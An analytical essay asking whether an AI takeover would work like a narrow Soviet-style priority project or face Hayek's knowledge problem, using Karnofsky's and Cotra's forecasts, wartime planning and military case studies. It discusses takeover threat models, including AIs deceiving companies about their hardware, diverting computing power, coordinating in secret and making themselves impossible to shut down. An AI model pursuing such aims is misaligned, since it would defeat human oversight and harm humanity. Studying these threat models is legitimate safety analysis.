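# Whether an AI takeover would resemble a narrow priority project

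## The question and what it assumes

In a centrally planned economy, a state authority decides what factories make and who receives it, whereas in a market economy prices and private owners mostly determine this. States with planned economies, of which the Soviet Union was the largest, built nuclear weapons and space rockets very quickly, partly because planners gave these projects first claim on materials and skilled people. The same states often could not keep shops stocked with shoes, meat or spare parts. If AI systems tried to seize power from humanity, would the attempt be more like building those weapons and rockets, or more like keeping the shops stocked?

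A narrow priority project, such as building a rocket, has one overriding aim, a recognisable finish and first claim on resources. Broad provision, such as keeping shops stocked, involves continuously supplying many different goods and services to meet competing wants, with no single finish. If seizing power is a narrow priority project, the familiar weaknesses of planning would not protect people until they had already lost. If it requires broad provision, those weaknesses could slow the attempt or make it fail while people could still resist.

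### What counts as an AI takeover

An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) similarly describes the risk that sufficiently advanced AI might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people do not share, and able to overpower humanity. The paper lists a takeover by whichever humans control such AI as a separate danger. A coup by generals who use AI would therefore not count as an AI takeover.

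The definition of an AI takeover does not require human extinction. In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks it plausible that AI systems could robustly control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She also finds it confusing to say what counts as "takeover", and for forecasting she prefers a more concrete milestone, a population of AIs that could keep copying itself if every human died. The difficulty of defining takeover matters for the comparison with planned economies because a project must have a recognisable end to count as narrow.

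### Millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argued that AI systems could win such a contest through numbers and resources, without being far cleverer than people. He wrote it some months before the release of ChatGPT, and his figures date from then. He left aside why AIs would attack. By "defeat" he literally meant that all humans would be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. He imagined a system that could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and supposed that it would arrive around 2036.

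Karnofsky's numbers follow from how much more computation it takes to train an AI model than to run it. He took his framework from an earlier report by Cotra, and assumed that training the system would take 10^30 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky treated this number as a starting point, because the copies could reach billions by earning money to rent more hardware or by finding ways to fit more copies onto the hardware they had.

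Karnofsky argued that AIs could keep people from switching off their servers by setting up an "AI headquarters" on property they got through human allies, or by deceiving a company about what its own machines were doing. There they could build up money, robots and weapons until they were ready to attack. Some critics expect rival governments and companies, each with its own AIs, to hold one another in check. Karnofsky replied that only the totals on each side matter if the AIs coordinate against humans.

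Much depends on that "if". Karnofsky assumed coordination, asking the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AIs that work together to overthrow them. In a footnote, he left the mechanics open and suggested that the AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. That assumption is reasonable in an essay about whether such an attack could succeed at all, but it doesn't explain how several hundred million workers would decide who does what.

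Later estimates of the workforce vary widely. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) calculated for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. A person thinking for eight hours produces roughly 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5, the company's model at the time, used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a human working day, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the approaches, they estimated that OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of about 7 million workers on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

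Other forecasters' estimates differ. *Counting AGIs*, a review of such estimates, reports that the researcher Tom Davidson estimated 300,000 simultaneous copies of the older GPT-4, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI matched people in all areas. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at fifty times human speed, on 6% of its computing power. On paper, those copies would do the work of fifty million people, but the company would have only a million of them to coordinate. The coordination problem is large on any of these estimates, but its size depends on speed as well as headcount. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the staff of the world's largest employer at 2.1 million.

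Copies of one model do have an advantage over a human workforce, since they share the same training and may well want the same things. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. But copies with the same values can still have different information. A copy that runs a warehouse in Rotterdam will learn things that a copy in Osaka doesn't know, and sending everything to every copy takes time and computing power.

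Another objection is that an organization might not be able to use so many workers. If a manager at a trading firm gained a thousand or a million new staff overnight, there would be too many to supervise directly, so the manager would have to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy before most of them could contribute. Robots digging in a mine need fairly little coordination, but analysts have to do their tasks in the right order and avoid undoing each other's work. Turning research into physical products also takes time, because somebody has to test the designs and find the components, and a regulator often has to approve the result.

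This is a good objection to the idea that several hundred million AIs would be useful at once. It is a weaker objection to the idea of takeover, which may need far fewer. Research might also split into parts that need little supervision, companies would have years to adapt while AI was weaker, and more capable AIs could manage the rest. In a takeover, the AIs would have to organise themselves without a human manager, and it is unclear how much one centre among them could know.

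### The knowledge problem

Central direction means that one centre decides the actions of all the parts. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is the classic account of why this is so hard for a whole economy. The knowledge needed is dispersed, local and partly unspoken, so no centre can gather it. Economists call this the knowledge problem.

Take a corner shop in a hot week. The owner knows that Saturday's football match will empty the drinks shelf, that the wholesaler's driver will make a second trip if somebody rings before noon, and that the old fridge in the back still works. A ministry would know none of this. Its statistics would put her lemonade under "soft drinks" along with everybody else's, and Hayek's complaint about such statistics was that they discard differences of place and quality which may decide the matter. In a market the owner acts on what she knows,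 and from prices she learns the little she needs to know about everyone else. If sugar runs short on another continent, lemonade costs her more and she orders less of it, without ever hearing why. (Hayek's own example was tin.)

Hayek thought central planners could handle some kinds of knowledge better than others. He allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge available. He also wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", and that the planners' task would be "much less formidable" if they could fix detailed plans well ahead and keep to them. A rocket programme with a settled design and a protected budget comes fairly close to that condition, unlike a fight against an enemy who reacts. Hayek drew neither comparison, but his remark about change lends some support to both sides of the dispute over AI takeover.

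AI may change the knowledge problem itself. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that it makes central control more feasible in two ways: it turns local know-how into data that can travel, and it lets a centre process far more of that data than any human could. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafes. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction of both cafes multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort. Let α be the share of the ordinary return, the one she gets working with headquarters on her own cafe, that she could earn alone. The parties bargain over the proceeds according to what each adds to the possible coalitions. Setting aside a term that appears either way, a manager's incentive to make the effort is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafes and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them.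 Headquarters' own incentive is stronger under central ownership, so centralisation is sure to produce more whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

A manager who could earn half the return alone (α = 0.5) does better under central ownership if joint direction multiplies the return by more than 2.5.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model Hayek's case by assuming that a local manager's knowledge cannot be transferred. Headquarters then gains nothing by adding the second cafe's ovens to the first, because the ovens are useless without what the second manager knows, and local ownership produces more. Once AI can extract that knowledge, the inequality favouring joint ownership applies again. This is a serious argument that the knowledge problem may shrink, though they also discuss conditions that could still favour decentralisation. But they are studying how ownership makes people invest effort in a business, and their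 model doesn't include anyone trying to sabotage it.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* replies to arguments of this kind. Its argument about unspoken skill, such as a bank manager's sense that something is wrong with a borrower, is not very secure, since the essay concedes that self-driving cars overcame an earlier claim that schooling in theory could never replace a driver's skill. Its stronger argument is about knowledge that does not exist until somebody acts. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys repeatedly found no demand for a tape player that could not record. More survey data would not have helped, because people came to want the Walkman partly through seeing it on sale. Similarly, an enemy's response to a move in a conflict may not be settled until the move is made, and by then the enemy has learned something too. AI systems could learn from trials,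 as firms do, but they would still have to run them.

### The argument and its rival

From these pieces one can build an argument that planning's weaknesses would come too late to save anyone. It has four premises, of which the third and fourth are also inferences:

1. Central direction works for narrow priority projects.
2. An AI takeover has a clear, measurable objective.
3. An AI takeover therefore suits central direction.
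4. The limits of planning would therefore bite only afterwards, when the AIs had to govern.

This is a reconstruction that none of the writers above put forward. Karnofsky described a vast population acting together, but he did not say that one centre would direct it. Hayek wrote about economies that serve many people's wants, not about machines or conquest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write about control inside firms and economies. Cotra's remark about AIs that rule while relying on human labour suggests one reason governing might be hard, since those workers would need food and much else. She draws no conclusion about planning from it.

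The step to premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because a clear objective is only part of what makes a project narrow. Checkmate is a clear objective, but a chess player still cannot write down the winning moves before the opponent has replied. One player can direct all the pieces well, but that player can see the whole board. In a struggle for control of the world, both sides would lack much of the relevant information.

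The rival view holds that humans would be an adaptive opponent, one that observes, conceals, learns and changes course in response to what the AIs do. On this view, beating such an opponent is open-ended, because each success prompts a countermove and changes what the AIs need. To keep up, they would need a broad range of resources, including electricity, repairs, transport, fresh information from thousands of places, and human helpers with wants of their own. Karnofsky did not read his own sketch this way, but one can, because his AIs trade, rent property, recruit people and build factories before they attack. If this view is right, the AIs would face the knowledge problem during the contest, and premise 4 would be false.

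The rival view also has a gap, because it assumes humans would have time to adapt. They would have none if an attack succeeded before anyone understood it. Both views also assume that the limits of central direction would constrain the AIs, which is true only if the AIs need central direction. Copies with a common aim might each act on local knowledge, much as the shop owner does, leaving much less to be decided centrally.

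## What makes a priority project narrow

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in 1961 using much the same planning methods that left its shops without enough shoes, so good planning cannot fully explain such successes. Much of the explanation lies in how officials responded when materials ran short.

### How priority works

Richard Ericson's encyclopedia article *Command Economy* explains that officials in a command, or centrally planned, economy ration materials in physical amounts. A factory manager receives a set number of tonnes of steel rather than money that could be spent on something else. Ericson treats this rationing as the system's defining institution because it lets planners move resources to whatever they think is most urgent and keeps managers from using them for anything else.

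Soviet planners could never ration everything in detail. Popov (2022), in *The central planning model of the Soviet Union of 1950-1970s*, estimates that they dealt with between 500,000 and 750,000 items, while the country's factories made 25 million varieties of goods. He argues that planners influenced the economy more by choosing which investment projects came first than by setting output targets.

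Planners also set targets too high on purpose. *The Changing Soviet Priority Economy* (Hildebrandt and Staugaard, 1991), a study for the American research organisation RAND, reports that planners took the previous year's output and added an increment that firms would struggle to reach, partly to uncover reserves that managers were hiding. This made shortages almost certain, so officials needed a rule for deciding who would go without.

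Under that rule, suppliers served the favoured sector first. Shortages fell on a buffer sector, a low-priority part of the economy that was usually light industry and farming. If the favoured sector still ran short, officials stepped in. For the defence industry, the Military-Industrial Commission did this by moving defence orders to the head of the queue. A 1967 ranking in the journal of the state supply committee put military production first, other current industrial production second, consumption third and new construction last of six.

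How much a priority project takes from other users depends heavily on the size of the favoured group. Suppose a plan promises users 100 units of steel in total, but only 80 arrive. If officials cut everybody equally, each user gets 80% of its planned amount. If a rocket programme with a claim of 20 units has absolute priority instead, it gets all 20, and the other users share the remaining 60. They had planned on 80, so they get 75% of their planned amount, only five percentage points less than under equal cuts.

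If the favoured claims come to 70 units, because tanks, dams and machine tools have joined the rockets, 10 units remain for users who had planned on 30. Those users get 33%. If the favoured claims come to 90, officials cannot meet even those, and everyone else gets nothing. In general, when the supply is S and the priority claims are P, the remaining users receive a fraction

(S − P) / (100 − P)

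of their plan, as long as P is no larger than S. The fraction falls slowly at first and then very fast.

Priority therefore depends on most things not having it. Hildebrandt and Staugaard cite a Soviet economist's estimate that the state's special "target programmes" might take up to 25% of the resources for developing the economy. The economist recognised that giving high priority to a larger share would defeat the purpose. In 1941 and 1942, the American armed forces attached the top rating to so many orders that suppliers could no longer tell from it whom to serve first, and officials had to add AA and AAA grades above the original A. From 1943, officials allotted quantities of steel, copper and aluminium instead, so the amounts promised had to add up to the supply.

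The steel example understates the harm to the buffer, because sectors supply one another. Hildebrandt and Staugaard modelled an economy with defence, heavy industry, light industry and an infrastructure sector, such as transport, that serves the other three. Infrastructure is meant to provide 15 units of services, 5 to each. If a tenth of this is missing and light industry absorbs the whole loss, light industry gets 3.5 units instead of 5 and, on the model's fixed proportions, can make only 42 units of goods instead of 60. Heavy industry still takes 10 of those, which leaves consumers with 32 instead of 50. The 10% loss of infrastructure services therefore cuts consumer goods by 36% and leaves some of light industry's workers with nothing to do.

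They compared absolute priority with two other rules, one that cut all output in proportion and one that let firms bid for scarce inputs. When infrastructure failed, total output fell furthest under absolute priority, but it was the only rule that kept defence output at its target.

Ericson (1988), in *Priority, Duality, and Penetration in the Soviet Command Economy*, another RAND study, expressed the idea as a constraint. Leaders may weigh guns against butter while they are drawing up a plan. Once they have settled on a level of defence output, D, they treat it as something that officials must deliver at any feasible cost. If y₁ is civilian output and y₂ is defence output, the officials' problem is to

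maximise y₁ subject to y₂ ≥ D,

within the limits of labour, materials and factory capacity. All the bad luck then falls on y₁. Planners who want to be sure of D must also keep enough spare capacity in the defence plants for the worst case they can foresee, and in ordinary years that capacity stands idle. Yet the defence plants look very well run, because other people bear most of the cost of their reliability. Ericson's verdict was that the system was highly effective and economically inefficient.

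So the Soviet record is weaker evidence for the skill of central planners than it first appears. Having priorities also let them avoid much of the knowledge problem, though it did not solve it. An official who knows that tanks come before refrigerators does not need to know how much a refrigerator is worth to different families or how they will manage without one. Hildebrandt and Staugaard point out that planners relied on such simple rules partly because the centre could not deal with detail.

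People in the buffer sector did not always accept their low priority. Soviet firms employed fixers, called *tolkachi*, who found scarce inputs through semi-legal or illegal deals. Hildebrandt and Staugaard ran a version of their model in which light industry's fixers got all the infrastructure services they wanted. Defence then missed its target, even though some infrastructure services went unused elsewhere. The Soviet defence ministries protected themselves by making many of their own inputs. This probably helped for a time, but weapons grew more complex and came to depend on civilian technology that decades of low priority had left weak. Starving a buffer sector is therefore a better policy for a project that lasts a few years than for one that lasts decades.

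A Soviet rocket designer who ran out of steel could appeal to officials with the power to take it from somebody else. AIs preparing to seize power would at first have no such officials to appeal to. They would have to buy what they needed, persuade people to supply it, or divert computing power and equipment that a company had obtained for other purposes. Their needs might be small compared with the world economy, which would help them stay unnoticed but would not give them priority over other users.

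### Five meanings of "narrow"

A small share of resources is only one of the things people have in mind when they call a project narrow. There are at least five:

1. The project has one overriding aim, so that when two claims conflict, people know which must give way.
2. It has a completion test, which is a way to tell that the final goal has been reached.
3. It has a progress measure, which is a way to tell, before the end, how close the goal is and which action brings it closer.
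4. The task does not fight back. Nobody changes the problem in order to defeat the people working on it.
5. The project uses a small share of total resources, so that a buffer can absorb its shortages.

A project can meet one of these conditions without the other. A thief trying combinations on a safe has a completion test, because the door opens, but no progress measure, because the five-hundredth wrong combination looks the same as the first. A health ministry trying to reduce infant deaths can measure its progress every year but will never be able to say it has finished.

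| Condition | Moon landing | Smallpox eradication | World war |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overriding aim | Yes | Yes, within the programme | Largely |
| Completion test | A crew lands and returns | Two years without a case | Surrender, if that is the aim |
| Progress measure | Good | Good, after a change of method | Poor |
| Task does not fight back | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Small share of resources | Yes | Yes | No |

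The Moon landing meets all five conditions. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out, which left little room for argument about what would count as success. The steps towards it were also easy to check. Astronauts steered one spacecraft close to another in Earth orbit in 1965, docked with one in 1966, flew round the Moon in December 1968, and flew a landing craft to within about 15 kilometres of the surface in May 1969. The programme was enormous for an engineering project, but at its peak the American space agency spent less than 1% of national output. The Soviet Union was a rival, but it could only try to get there first and had no way to make the Moon harder to reach.

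Smallpox is a less clear case. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, the last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The whole effort cost about $300 million. At first the campaign measured its progress by the share of people vaccinated, which was the wrong measure. In parts of India the disease kept spreading after teams had vaccinated most of the population, and the campaign did better once its workers looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. Smallpox was unusually stable, and although a virus can evolve, it can't plan as people can. The campaign against polio began in 1988 and missed its target date of 2000, and militants in Pakistan and Afghanistan have killed vaccinators. A vaccination campaign therefore meets the fourth condition only where people do not obstruct it.

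A world war has an overriding aim, and the Allies gave theirs a completion test in 1943 when they demanded unconditional surrender. But war does badly on the other criteria for a narrow project. Commanders find progress hard to measure, and the enemy responds to what they do. The United States also devoted about two-fifths of its national output to fighting the Second World War, far too much for the buffer mechanism to work as it does for a rocket. War is also the case most like a takeover, at least if people resist.

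### The economists' dispute over war

War has nevertheless been one of the main arguments for central planning. The economists who debated it were mostly thinking about producing weapons, which differs a good deal from using them. Workers in an aircraft factory may face air raids, but the aluminium they work with does not adapt to thwart them as an enemy in battle does.

Otto Neurath, a Viennese economist and philosopher, studied war economies before 1914 and then helped run one in the Austrian war ministry. In 1919 he published a collection whose German title means *Through War Economy to Economy in Kind*. He argued that the war had shown planning in kind to be feasible. Governments had counted their grain, metal and workers, decided what the army needed, and allocated supplies to meet those needs without regard to profit. He thought a peacetime government could do the same for housing and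 food. He also thought planners didn't need a single unit for adding everything up. For example, the choice between burning coal and damming a river depends partly on how much one cares about later generations who will want the coal, and he did not believe a price could settle that. Ericson's article traces the idea of a command economy back to him.

Ludwig von Mises gave the example of a railway in a 1920 essay that Hayek later included in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (Pierson, Mises and colleagues, 1935). A new line saves labour and coal in moving goods, but it uses up iron, machinery and other labour. Hours of labour and tonnes of iron cannot be added together, so Mises argued that without market prices, planners cannot tell whether what the line saves is worth more than what it uses up. They can build a working railway, but they will not know whether it has made the country richer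 or poorer.

Mises made no exception for war. In a passage from *Human Action* (1949) that the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) quotes, he agreed that the United States had to turn nearly all its production over to the armed forces in the Second World War, but denied that this required "controls and priorities". He argued that if the government had raised the whole cost by taxing and borrowing, civilians would have had less to spend, and firms would have sought military orders instead. This is plausible over a few years, but less so in the first months of a war, when a government may not be able to wait for falling sales to lead car makers to build tanks.

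Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics conceded much of what Neurath wanted. In *Economic Planning and International Order* (1937), he accepted that a state with labour, materials and engineers can build factories and run them competently, and that people will find some use for what they make. His "root question" was whether the same resources would have been more useful elsewhere. The best wheat land in the world may be worth more if planted with asparagus. An engineer or an agronomist can advise on how to grow either crop but cannot say which one people would rather have.

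Robbins then spent much of the war as head of the Economic Section of the Cabinet Offices. In lectures published in 1947, he accepted that total war is different because the country has one overriding aim, and the competing wants of peacetime largely give way to it. The Spectator's *Breaking the Economic Deadlock* (1947), a review of the lectures, reports his view that much of the apparatus of control had served its purpose in the war but was now breaking down. But he recalled that even in wartime the apparatus involved "smoke-filled committee rooms" in which officials tried to get snap decisions out of ministers who had other things on their minds.

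People who share a single aim can also still disagree about how to use their resources to achieve it. In 1942 and early 1943, British commanders all wanted to win the war, but they quarrelled over whether long-range aircraft would do more to win it by bombing Germany or by protecting convoys in the Atlantic. This was Robbins's root question, applied to winning a war instead of satisfying consumers' wants.

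*Planning in Practice* (Devons, 1950) describes the problem of coordinating production within one industry. It draws on Ely Devons's work in the planning division of Britain's Ministry of Aircraft Production, which at its peak directed more than 1.8 million workers. The ministry had high priority and its output was easy to count, but its planners still had great trouble matching the supply of parts, because an aircraft needs its airframe, engines, propellers and instruments at the same time. For much of the war the ministry set targets above what firms could achieve, to spur them on. Suppliers who believed the targets made parts for airframes that did not exist, and the rest had to guess how many parts were needed. Dividing the work among specialists made each piece manageable, but somebody then had to coordinate specialists who knew little about each other's products.

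Britain still built more than 100,000 aircraft. Devons's evidence shows that central direction was much less orderly than the word "plan" suggests, even with an aim about as narrow as a government ever has. It does not show that central direction failed at the task.

More recent critics have treated such troubles as typical. Coyne (2020), in *Defense, Peace, and War Economics*, surveys economists in the tradition of Mises and Hayek and finds a knowledge problem in every war economy, because planners outside a market cannot use prices to value their resources. Coyne adds a "power problem", which is that planners need wide discretion to carry out their plan and handle surprises, and this discretion can damage the domestic economy. Coyne and Hall (2019), in *State-Provided Defense as Noncomprehensive Planning*, apply both points to the American defence sector, where the state plans one part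 of an economy that otherwise relies on markets.

Separating effectiveness from efficiency, as Ericson did, resolves much of the dispute. Neurath was right that a government can direct a large part of an economy towards war, though his evidence for doing without money is much weaker, since the war economies he studied kept using it. His critics correctly argued that such a government wastes a lot and has no good way of finding out how much. They cared about the waste because they wanted to know which system would serve citizens best.

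Waste matters less to the question about AI, because AIs that took control of the world inefficiently would still have taken control of it. Their waste would help people only if it left the AIs short of something they needed to win, which seems more likely in a long and evenly matched contest than in a short one.

### Knowing how to do it

The five conditions don't cover whether anybody knows how to do the job. The economist Richard Nelson took up this problem in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). Many Americans were asking why a country that could put men on the Moon could not end poverty, bad schools and crime in its inner cities. They often concluded that the government lacked the will or had not hired the right experts.

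Nelson thought this was too simple. The Moon programme needed a lot of new engineering, but engineers had strong theories to work from and could test their designs, and few people stood to lose if it succeeded. In the ghetto, people disagreed about what a solution would look like and who should pay for it. Even when they agreed on a goal, such as helping children read better, nobody had a method that worked reliably from one school to the next, and more money and a more determined centre would not have produced one.

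He did not think technical projects were safe either. Two of his cases were the American supersonic airliner and the fast breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. In both, the government backed an expensive design while it still doubted that the product would be worth having. The airliner had a clear aim and an obvious completion test, but a completion test cannot show whether a project is worth starting, and Congress cancelled the airliner in 1971.

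Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson turned some of this into advice in *Three rules for technological fixes* (2008) on when a technology can solve a social problem without anyone having to reform society first. The technology should itself contain most of what connects the cause to the effect. People should be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. And research is most likely to help when it improves an existing standard technical core. Vaccines do well on all three. A good vaccine works in much the same way in a village clinic as in a teaching hospital, people can count the cases it prevents, and researchers can build on earlier vaccines. The results of a new way of teaching reading depend far more on the teacher, the class and what happens at home.

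Sarewitz and Nelson's rules were not written about conquest, but they suggest that an AI takeover would meet them only in part. A weapon that disabled its targets whatever they did would have its effect built in, as a vaccine does. Winning over a thousand officials would not, because the result would depend on each official. Some parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computer networks, also have a technical core that attackers have improved for decades. The takeover as a whole has no such core, because nobody has ever taken control of the entire world.

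## Whether a takeover has a measurable objective

A takeover could be unprecedented and still have the clear, measurable objective that the argument about planning depends on. The 1969 Moon landing was also unprecedented, and people could easily tell when it had happened. The best case for a takeover having such an objective comes from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, although they are about what AI will be able to do, not about planning.

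### Goals that an alien could judge

In a 2026 essay on milestones, published in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks what would happen to each sector of the economy if the people in it stopped work. Farm output would fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters do nothing by themselves. A sector reaches what she calls adequacy when machines could first keep it going without people, however badly. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes a computer play worse.

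Suppose that people and AIs together make 100 units of something. If the AIs alone could make 5 units and the people alone could make 40, the sector has reached adequacy but not parity. If the AIs alone could make 70 and the people alone 20, it has reached parity. If the AIs alone could make 110, it has reached supremacy. The output lost by removing the people and the output lost by removing the AIs need not add up to 100, because people and AIs make each other more productive.

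Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, the factories that make them, those factories' equipment, and power plants. She thought AI research was very close to adequacy and might already have reached it. She expected parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within a year after that. She expected the resulting AIs to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so reaching the production milestones would mainly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places. But Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, thinks AI may never be able to sustain itself without people.

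Cotra thinks supremacy at making AI from raw materials would bring supremacy at almost any physical contest with an objective result, because making AI this way takes so many different skills. She counts a result as objective if you could explain the goal to an alien who could then judge whether it had happened, as with launching something into space, mining ore or blowing something up. By that stage, she writes, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

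A takeover does seem to consist largely of facts that an alien could check, such as who occupies a building or who controls a missile. One might say that the AIs have finished when:

1. no human group can shut them down;
2. no human group can retake the computing hardware they run on;
3. no human group can win a fight against them.

None of these tests requires the AIs to know what people want. A ministry that tries to keep its citizens well supplied has to compare shoes with meat and this year's meat with next year's, but an AI that only wants to stay switched on doesn't have to make such comparisons. AIs would also know a lot about their own hardware, since they could list their data centres and check every minute which ones were still responding. They might not need very exact measurements either, because an attacker with ten times the force it needs can win even if it badly misjudges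 the enemy's strength.

### What the tests leave open

Cotra's claim about physical contests covers only goals that an alien could judge, so it doesn't establish that a takeover is such a goal. In her earlier Planned Obsolescence essay on self-sufficient AI, she found it confusing even to say what counts as a takeover.

All three tests concern what people are able to do, but an observer sees only what they actually do, which is one source of confusion. Suppose, as Cotra thinks possible, that the AIs are in control but still depend on people, such as engineers who run their power stations and obey out of fear. The AIs fail the shutdown test because the engineers could stop the turbines tomorrow, but the AIs stay in control because no engineer dares to. We could instead test whether any human group *would* shut the AIs down, but then the result depends on how brave the engineers will be in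 the future.

Cotra's own milestones share this difficulty. She defines adequacy by what would happen if the people left, and she points out that nobody will easily notice when AI research first reaches it, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely do it.

The test about winning a fight is harder still, because it is a negative claim about the whole world. The organisers of the smallpox campaign had a similar problem and dealt with it by waiting for two years without a case. That worked because an infected person usually develops a visible rash within a few weeks. People with hidden weapons can stay quiet for as long as they like, so after two peaceful years they might still be waiting to use them. Even human extinction would be hard to confirm, because someone might still be alive in a shelter.

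The hardware test is the best of the three, at least for machines that the AIs already hold. Perhaps the AIs could rely on it alone if they guarded their data centres and power stations so heavily that it no longer mattered who else was out there. They would still have to decide how much guarding was enough, which depends on the strength of people they might not have found.

The AIs could win even if nobody could say exactly when they had won. But a centre that directs a campaign needs a way to measure progress long before the end, because it has to decide whether the next thousand agents should break into networks, build robots or recruit human helpers. Knowing what victory looks like isn't enough to work out which of these would bring it closer.

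### What the victors of 1991 did not know

The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 had satellites, stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs, and it soon controlled the air. Its crews flew more than 68,000 armed sorties, while the Iraqis flew fewer than 1,000. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) shows that the coalition still could not tell how close it was to some of its main objectives.

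Destroying Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was one of the coalition's aims in the 1991 Gulf War. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Iraqis had concluded that large reactors were too easy to hit. They turned to enriched uranium and pursued three ways of making it at once. They also scattered the work, bought parts through front companies and built decoy sites. Once the bombing began, they moved and hid nuclear material. In the last days of the war, coalition planners had identified fewer than half of the sites involved. The bombing halted the work, but United Nations inspectors had to find out after the war how much of the programme had survived.

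In December 1990 Iraq also prepared to use biological weapons against coalition troops. Outsiders learned of this only in August 1995, after some of Saddam Hussein's closest associates defected. Watts notes that if the Iraqis had destroyed all the physical evidence and everyone involved had died without talking, the information would have been lost for good.

The coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, wanted to damage the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, so badly that it could no longer threaten another country. In 1993 people were still arguing about whether he had succeeded. The question was settled in October 1994, when Guard units with tanks that had escaped destruction moved to threaten Kuwait again, and the United States sent forces back to the Gulf. More satellite photographs in 1991 would not have ended the argument, because it was partly about what Iraq would do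 later. Watts treats this as a case of information dispersed in time.

None of this stopped the coalition from winning. Freeing Kuwait had a simple completion test, which the coalition met in 43 days. Watts was also arguing that technology will not remove uncertainty from war, so he had reason to dwell on failures. And AIs would have far better sensors than anyone had in 1991. But the tests for a takeover are more like the test for eliminating the nuclear programme than the one for freeing Kuwait, because they require that no dangerous capability survives anywhere, including in places the victor doesn't know about.

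A small example shows how misleading a good-looking measure can be. Suppose there are 100 sites that an attacker wants to disable, and it knows about 60 of them. It disables 95% of the known sites, which is 57. Its reports show 95% success, but it has disabled only 57% of the total. Of the 43 sites still working, it has never heard of 40. If the attacker knows a share *k* of the sites and disables a share *d* of those, the share it has really disabled is

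*k* × *d*.

The attacker can observe *d*, the share of known sites it has disabled, but not *k*, the share of all sites it knows about. Its reports would show 95% whether it knew half the sites or nine-tenths of them, but the true figure would be 47.5% in the first case and 85.5% in the second. The reports also don't help it decide what to do next. If it knows 60 of 100 sites and has disabled 57, destroying the last three would raise the total from 57% to 60%, while finding another 20 and disabling 95% of those would raise it to 76%. Decoys would lower the true figure further, because if ten of the 60 known sites are fakes, disabling 95% of the list probably disables only 47 or 48 real ones.

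The attacker could try to estimate *k*, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two independent searches find 60 sites and 50 sites, with 30 sites on both lists. The second search found half of the sites that the first one found. If it also found half of all sites, there are about 100. AIs would have an advantage here because they could run a great many such searches. But the method gives too low an estimate if sites that are hard to find in one search tend to be hard to find in the other, as a deep bunker might be. If there are 100 sites but 40 appear on both lists for this reason, the estimate would be 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75. The attacker might then disable 75 sites and think it had finished, with 25 still working.

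### Counting in Vietnam

Finding every target would still not be enough if the attacker measured the wrong thing. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis 2009) compares the American army's experience in Normandy and in Vietnam two decades later. In Normandy, commanders could follow their progress on a map. They counted the troops ashore, the territory they held and the Germans they had killed or captured, and more of each brought victory nearer. Even there, commanders sometimes learned little from these measures, as during three weeks in July 1944 when the Allies measured their progress in hedgerows.

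The Vietnam War had no front line, and holding ground meant little. At a meeting in Honolulu in February 1966, the American secretaries of defence and state gave General William Westmoreland a list of goals for the year. They included increasing the share of South Vietnam's people who lived in secure areas and inflicting losses on the enemy as fast as it could field men. Westmoreland believed he had to wear down the enemy before he could secure the countryside, so he concentrated on inflicting losses.

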